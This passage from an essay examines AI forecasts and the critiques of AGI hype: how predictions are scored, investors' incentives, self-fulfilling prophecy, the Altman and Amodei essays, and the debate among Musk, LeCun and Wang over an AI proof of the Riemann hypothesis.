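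Measuring calibration also takes many questions, and human-level AI will arrive only once, if at all, so we have to check shorter-term predictions instead. *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of these and names who made them. It grades as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned. But Alpöge and Claude resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, less than eleven months after his deadline, so he was closer than most people on the larger question of how soon AI could help solve one.

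A forecaster can also do well on every short-term question and be badly wrong about the long-term one. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will come, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. It cites Lifland and the start-up Mechanize as an example. When both sides predicted the same score, getting that score is no reason to prefer either side.

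The EA Forum scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay of the same name, which forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. "On track" means only that a prediction has not failed yet, so the only prediction with a final grade so far was wrong. But the scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each grade. Forecasters who disagree about a takeoff could do the same for the questions that divide them, such as whether each doubling of AI software will take less time than the last once AI does most of the research.

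## What do the stories do for those who tell them?

A company can raise money on a forecast years before anyone can tell whether it was right. Critics of the industry therefore ask what people gain now by predicting superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. They usually criticize predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

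### What the critics offer as evidence

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025), an editor at MIT Technology Review, compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He found that both offer a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future for those who see the hidden truth, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world. He drew on interviews and the history of the term AGI, and conceded that the analogy isn't perfect. Conspiracy theorists usually accuse somebody of a secret plot, for instance, and most people who expect AGI don't. His best point is about flexibility, because a believer can always move the date or redefine AGI. But some believers give up that flexibility, as Kokotajlo's group did when it named dates and then reported that events were running behind them.

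In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for flexible promises to transform civilisation at some vague, distant time. Nobody can check these promises now, so money and attention keep coming. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints, but a promise as broad as AGI can outlive many products because its supporters can attach it to the next one.

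The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute's clearest example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change. By this reasoning, the world should build more data centres and let AGI find the solution. The argument doesn't require anyone to explain how AGI would do so, and the data centres would produce emissions before any solution arrived.

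AI Now also cites a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that confident company statements didn't reflect a consensus, but weaker evidence against AGI itself, since a respondent could expect it soon by some other method. AI Now also endorses the stronger view that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already created. This is hard to maintain after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof counts as a remix, then remixing can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

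In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements inspired the race to build AGI and inherited ideas from eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which wants minds to spread through space), the rationalism of the LessWrong community, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives priority to the far future). As evidence, they cite quotations, shared members and shared funders. In a timeline based on the paper, Globaia quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel promising "spacetime engineering and scientific 'future magic'".

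The overlaps are real. Julian Huxley, for example, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But the TESCREAL acronym groups people who want to stop AI development with people who want to speed it up, and a connection with eugenics doesn't show that a prediction about machines is wrong. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on this history. They argue that engineers test a product against its stated purpose, so nobody knows how to test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything.

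Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, relies more on physics in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one and promises endless profit and an escape from all limits, including death. Some of these promises fail a simple calculation. If humanity's energy use grew by 3% a year, it would equal the Sun's output in about a thousand years. Such growth therefore can't continue forever, but the calculation doesn't help predict whether it will continue over the next ten years.

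Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, compares technology as a whole to a religion in *Tech Agnostic* (2024). He finds doctrines, prophets, an apocalypse and rituals, such as reaching for one's phone from morning to night. His evidence comes largely from interviews and analogy, and much of it concerns ordinary users who have no opinion about a singularity. He wants to reform the faith and asks people to be agnostic about its promises.

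A few people have founded AI churches. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, set up Way of the Future to promote a godhead based on AI. He closed it around the end of 2020, gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil-rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023. Microsoft had meanwhile invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, which was offering a very similar machine as a commercial product. Open worship of AI has attracted very little money, so investors evidently want a financial return, whatever religious feelings they may also have.

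### Why a large promise attracts money and authority

Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, so they care a great deal about how large a success could be. A company with a 50% chance of being worth $1 billion has an expected value of $500 million. One with a 2% chance of building a machine worth $10 trillion has an expected value of $200 billion. If its founder doubles the promised value and the chance falls to 1.5%, the expected value rises to $300 billion. Founders can therefore gain more by enlarging a promise than by making it more believable, especially if nobody can measure the small probability.

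According to AI Now, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft counted AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profits. This is one of the easiest definitions to test, but it doesn't measure intelligence, and a company could meet it by selling enough advertising.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes venture capital as speculative in four ways. Investors imagine a future market, put money into companies without profits, bet on machines that don't exist yet, and may also claim to be protecting humanity. The claim to be protecting humanity brings authority as well as money. If AGI is coming anyway and only a few companies understand it, governments will ask those companies what to do. In an essay summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, the digital-humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop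 asking whether anyone should build it.

Warnings can have the same effect, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. AI Now argues that people who warn of extinction have helped the industry as much as anyone, partly by encouraging the American government to treat AI as a race against China. Similarly, Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in it, helped the British laboratory DeepMind find funding, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky presumably did not intend this, since he thinks AGI will probably kill everyone.

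### From announcement to capability

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction about AI could bring itself about in a similar way, but through more steps:

1. A company announces that superhuman AI is close.
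2. Investors believe it and provide money.
3. The company buys chips, builds data centres and hires researchers.
4. The researchers use the computing power to train larger models and run more experiments, which gives them a more capable system.
5. The new system earns money and makes the next announcement easier to believe.

DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel, who helped fund the Singularity Summit, around the time of the 2010 meeting, and he became an early investor. In January 2026 Zuckerberg promised Meta's investors a big year for "personal superintelligence". According to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Meta has since raised the low end of its spending forecast for the year at every quarterly report, from $115 billion to $135 billion.

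The fourth step depends on facts about machines, which belief can't change. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that ten times as much computing power lowered a language model's prediction error by about 11%. If the error had stopped falling, investors could not have gotten a better model by buying more chips. AI Now gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. It also promised broad advances in AI, and it missed its own goals. The blood-testing company Theranos raised about $700 million and never built the machine it had promised.

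Merton's bank is only a partial model for these stories, because belief alone was enough to make the false rumour about the bank true. Belief in the stories leads people to fund an attempt to make them come true, and that attempt may fail.

A prediction can be exaggerated and still help to bring about what it predicts. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 10% if nobody believes in it, and public belief attracts investment that adds half of whatever probability people give. If people say 60%, the true chance rises to 10% + 30%, or 40%. They have exaggerated, but their belief has also made AGI four times as likely. The only forecast that remains correct once everyone believes it is 20%, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%.

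This makes "myth" an awkward word for the prediction. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", a product of imagination that draws on the authority of science, and says that such fictions help create new technologies. But if a company builds the machine it described, "plan" would have been a better word than "fiction". The prediction could still be a living myth in MacIntyre's sense, because people organised their work and money around it.

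The same mechanism counts against the claim that AGI is inevitable. If investors' belief helps bring about AGI, losing that belief would delay AGI or perhaps prevent it.

### What Altman and Amodei promised

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, is about a thousand words long. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is about ten times as long and is unrelated to the article of the same title on Kurzweil's dates. Both essays contain some testable claims and others that mainly guide readers' hopes.

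| Claim | Who made it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible within "a few thousand days" | Altman | Wait, though 2,000 days end in 2030 and 5,000 in 2038 |
| 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Amodei | Count cures and deaths once powerful AI exists |
| Sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present income in about a decade | Amodei | Compare income per person |
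| Everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now | Altman | None, because "can" sets no date |
| An "eternal 1991", with liberal democracy triumphant for good | Amodei | It could fail, but nobody could ever confirm it |

China's income per person is roughly six to eight times Africa's, so closing the gap in ten years would take growth of about 20% to 23% a year. China managed around 10% in its best decades. Amodei presented the African catch-up as a dream scenario that wouldn't happen by default, so it is more a hope than a forecast.

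Amodei was more confident about medicine, where he predicted that AI could prevent or cure most diseases and might double the human lifespan. Nobody will reach 150 within ten years, but statisticians calculate life expectancy from each year's death rates, so a large fall in deaths among old people would raise it quickly. It is hard to date his predictions because they depend on when powerful AI arrives. He defined this as AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. People who believe it has now arrived should expect the medical results he predicted between 2031 and 2036.

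Other passages place the reader in history, as Kurzweil's epochs do. Altman puts the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and says the path to it is paved with compute, energy and human will. Barkett objects that the word "path" implies a destination fixed in advance, which makes a series of business decisions look like the next stage of history. But Altman also warns that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over. That warning makes the outcome depend on investment, which OpenAI was then seeking. Nine days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Investors were already negotiating before the essay was published, so it can't have contributed much to the deal.

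### The "self-exemption" charge

Barkett accuses both authors of rejecting the role of prophet and then taking it on. Amodei opens by criticising AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he wants to avoid propaganda and "sci-fi baggage". He then predicts the end of most disease and a lasting victory for democracy. According to Barkett, the opening makes these predictions more persuasive because Amodei seems to have seen through the usual hype.

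Careful writers often begin with a few reservations, so Barkett asks whether Amodei's affect the rest of the essay, for example by narrowing its claims or introducing real alternatives. He says they do not.

That verdict is too harsh, because Amodei does limit his claims. Barkett himself acknowledges that Amodei makes a real effort to do so by listing five things that intelligence can't simply overcome: the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. Amodei uses these limits to argue for a roughly tenfold speed-up in biology instead of a hundredfold one, although he doesn't rule out more. He also leaves mind uploading outside his ten-year window, while Kurzweil puts it at the centre of his vision.

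The charge is more convincing about authority. A chief executive can admit uncertainty about every date and still act as the person who tells humanity what its future should be. Amodei's five limits don't reduce that role, and Barkett notes that neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett's charge of "self-exemption" fits Altman poorly. Barkett quotes one sentence in which Altman says that the Intelligence Age will bring serious risks but that the benefits make them worth facing. Altman is admitting there that the future won't be entirely good, not denying that he is a prophet. This weakens Barkett's main finding, that rival companies produced the same pattern because of the position they share. Bernal wrote about humanity's mechanical successors in 1929 with no company to promote, so some of the pattern may come from the genre. To separate the two explanations, somebody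 would need to compare the executives with authors who have nothing to sell.

Barkett also acknowledges that his reading of the essays can show how Altman and Amodei try to gain authority, but not whether their readers grant it.

### Musk and Wang in November 2026

The Riemann proof prompted a much-quoted post by Musk on X on 22 November 2026: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he was replying to a joke about the proof, named no model and gave no specific evidence. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, so one proof doesn't come close to meeting it. People could check Musk's prediction for 2025, which failed, but they can't check his claims if he decides without a test when superintelligence has arrived.

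Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that it was a "rather strange kind of superintelligence". According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. Another user answered that the seventeen-year-olds had also had seventeen years of training. Musk had cited something AI can do and LeCun something it can't, and neither had agreed to the other's test beforehand.

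Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports an argument made on the same day by Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Wang considers proving the Riemann hypothesis the hardest intellectual feat ever, and AI research much easier, so he concludes that AI will be able to automate AI research. He sees the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". This argument treats difficulty as a single scale, so that anyone who can do the hardest task can do all the easier ones. It also makes experimentation sound like a minor obstacle, although economists disagree about whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion altogether.

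Wang also attacked a belief within the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely, calling it "lazy thinking". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that he urged companies to depart from their "default path". One can consistently say that superintelligence is arriving and that people can still change course.

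Barkett might see another self-exemption here, since Wang criticises unnamed colleagues while leading a laboratory named after superintelligence. Barkett's test is whether the criticism changes anything. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He added that Zuckerberg wants all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers, and less for AI that improves itself. The delay is a real change, but Meta would give up less by prioritising customers than a company with fewer users would, and its rising spending doesn't suggest that it plans to build much less.

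The response to Wang's essay offers some evidence on the question Barkett couldn't answer. Lichtenberg quotes Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, who wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the laboratories from handing control to machines. The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly also called for an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Neither concluded that Meta should be in charge. Two commentators don't represent the public, but their reaction shows that an executive's warning can also weaken his authority.

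### Who else has an interest?

An executive with a financial interest in saying that AGI is close might say so even if it weren't, so his unsupported word deserves less weight. But treating his financial interest as a refutation would be the genetic fallacy again.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company developing a different kind of AI, so he gains if investors lose faith in today's language models. Authors who attack the industry sell books and give talks, and a research group that opposes the power of large companies has a reason to doubt claims that make those companies sound important. Anyone who dismissed the optimists because of their motives would have to dismiss many of their critics too.

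Some people and companies have also acted against their own interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The delay gave a competitor the chance to go first, though Anthropic may not have known how much it would lose by waiting.

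Some people who call for a slowdown could benefit from one. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. He had registered his own AI company earlier that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up.

A real sacrifice is good evidence that someone believes what they say. Kokotajlo's refusal makes it very hard to claim that he talks about superhuman AI only for money. But it doesn't make his predicted dates more accurate. Charles Laughead was also sincere, and he lost his job as a college doctor after promoting Dorothy Martin's prediction of a flood that never came.
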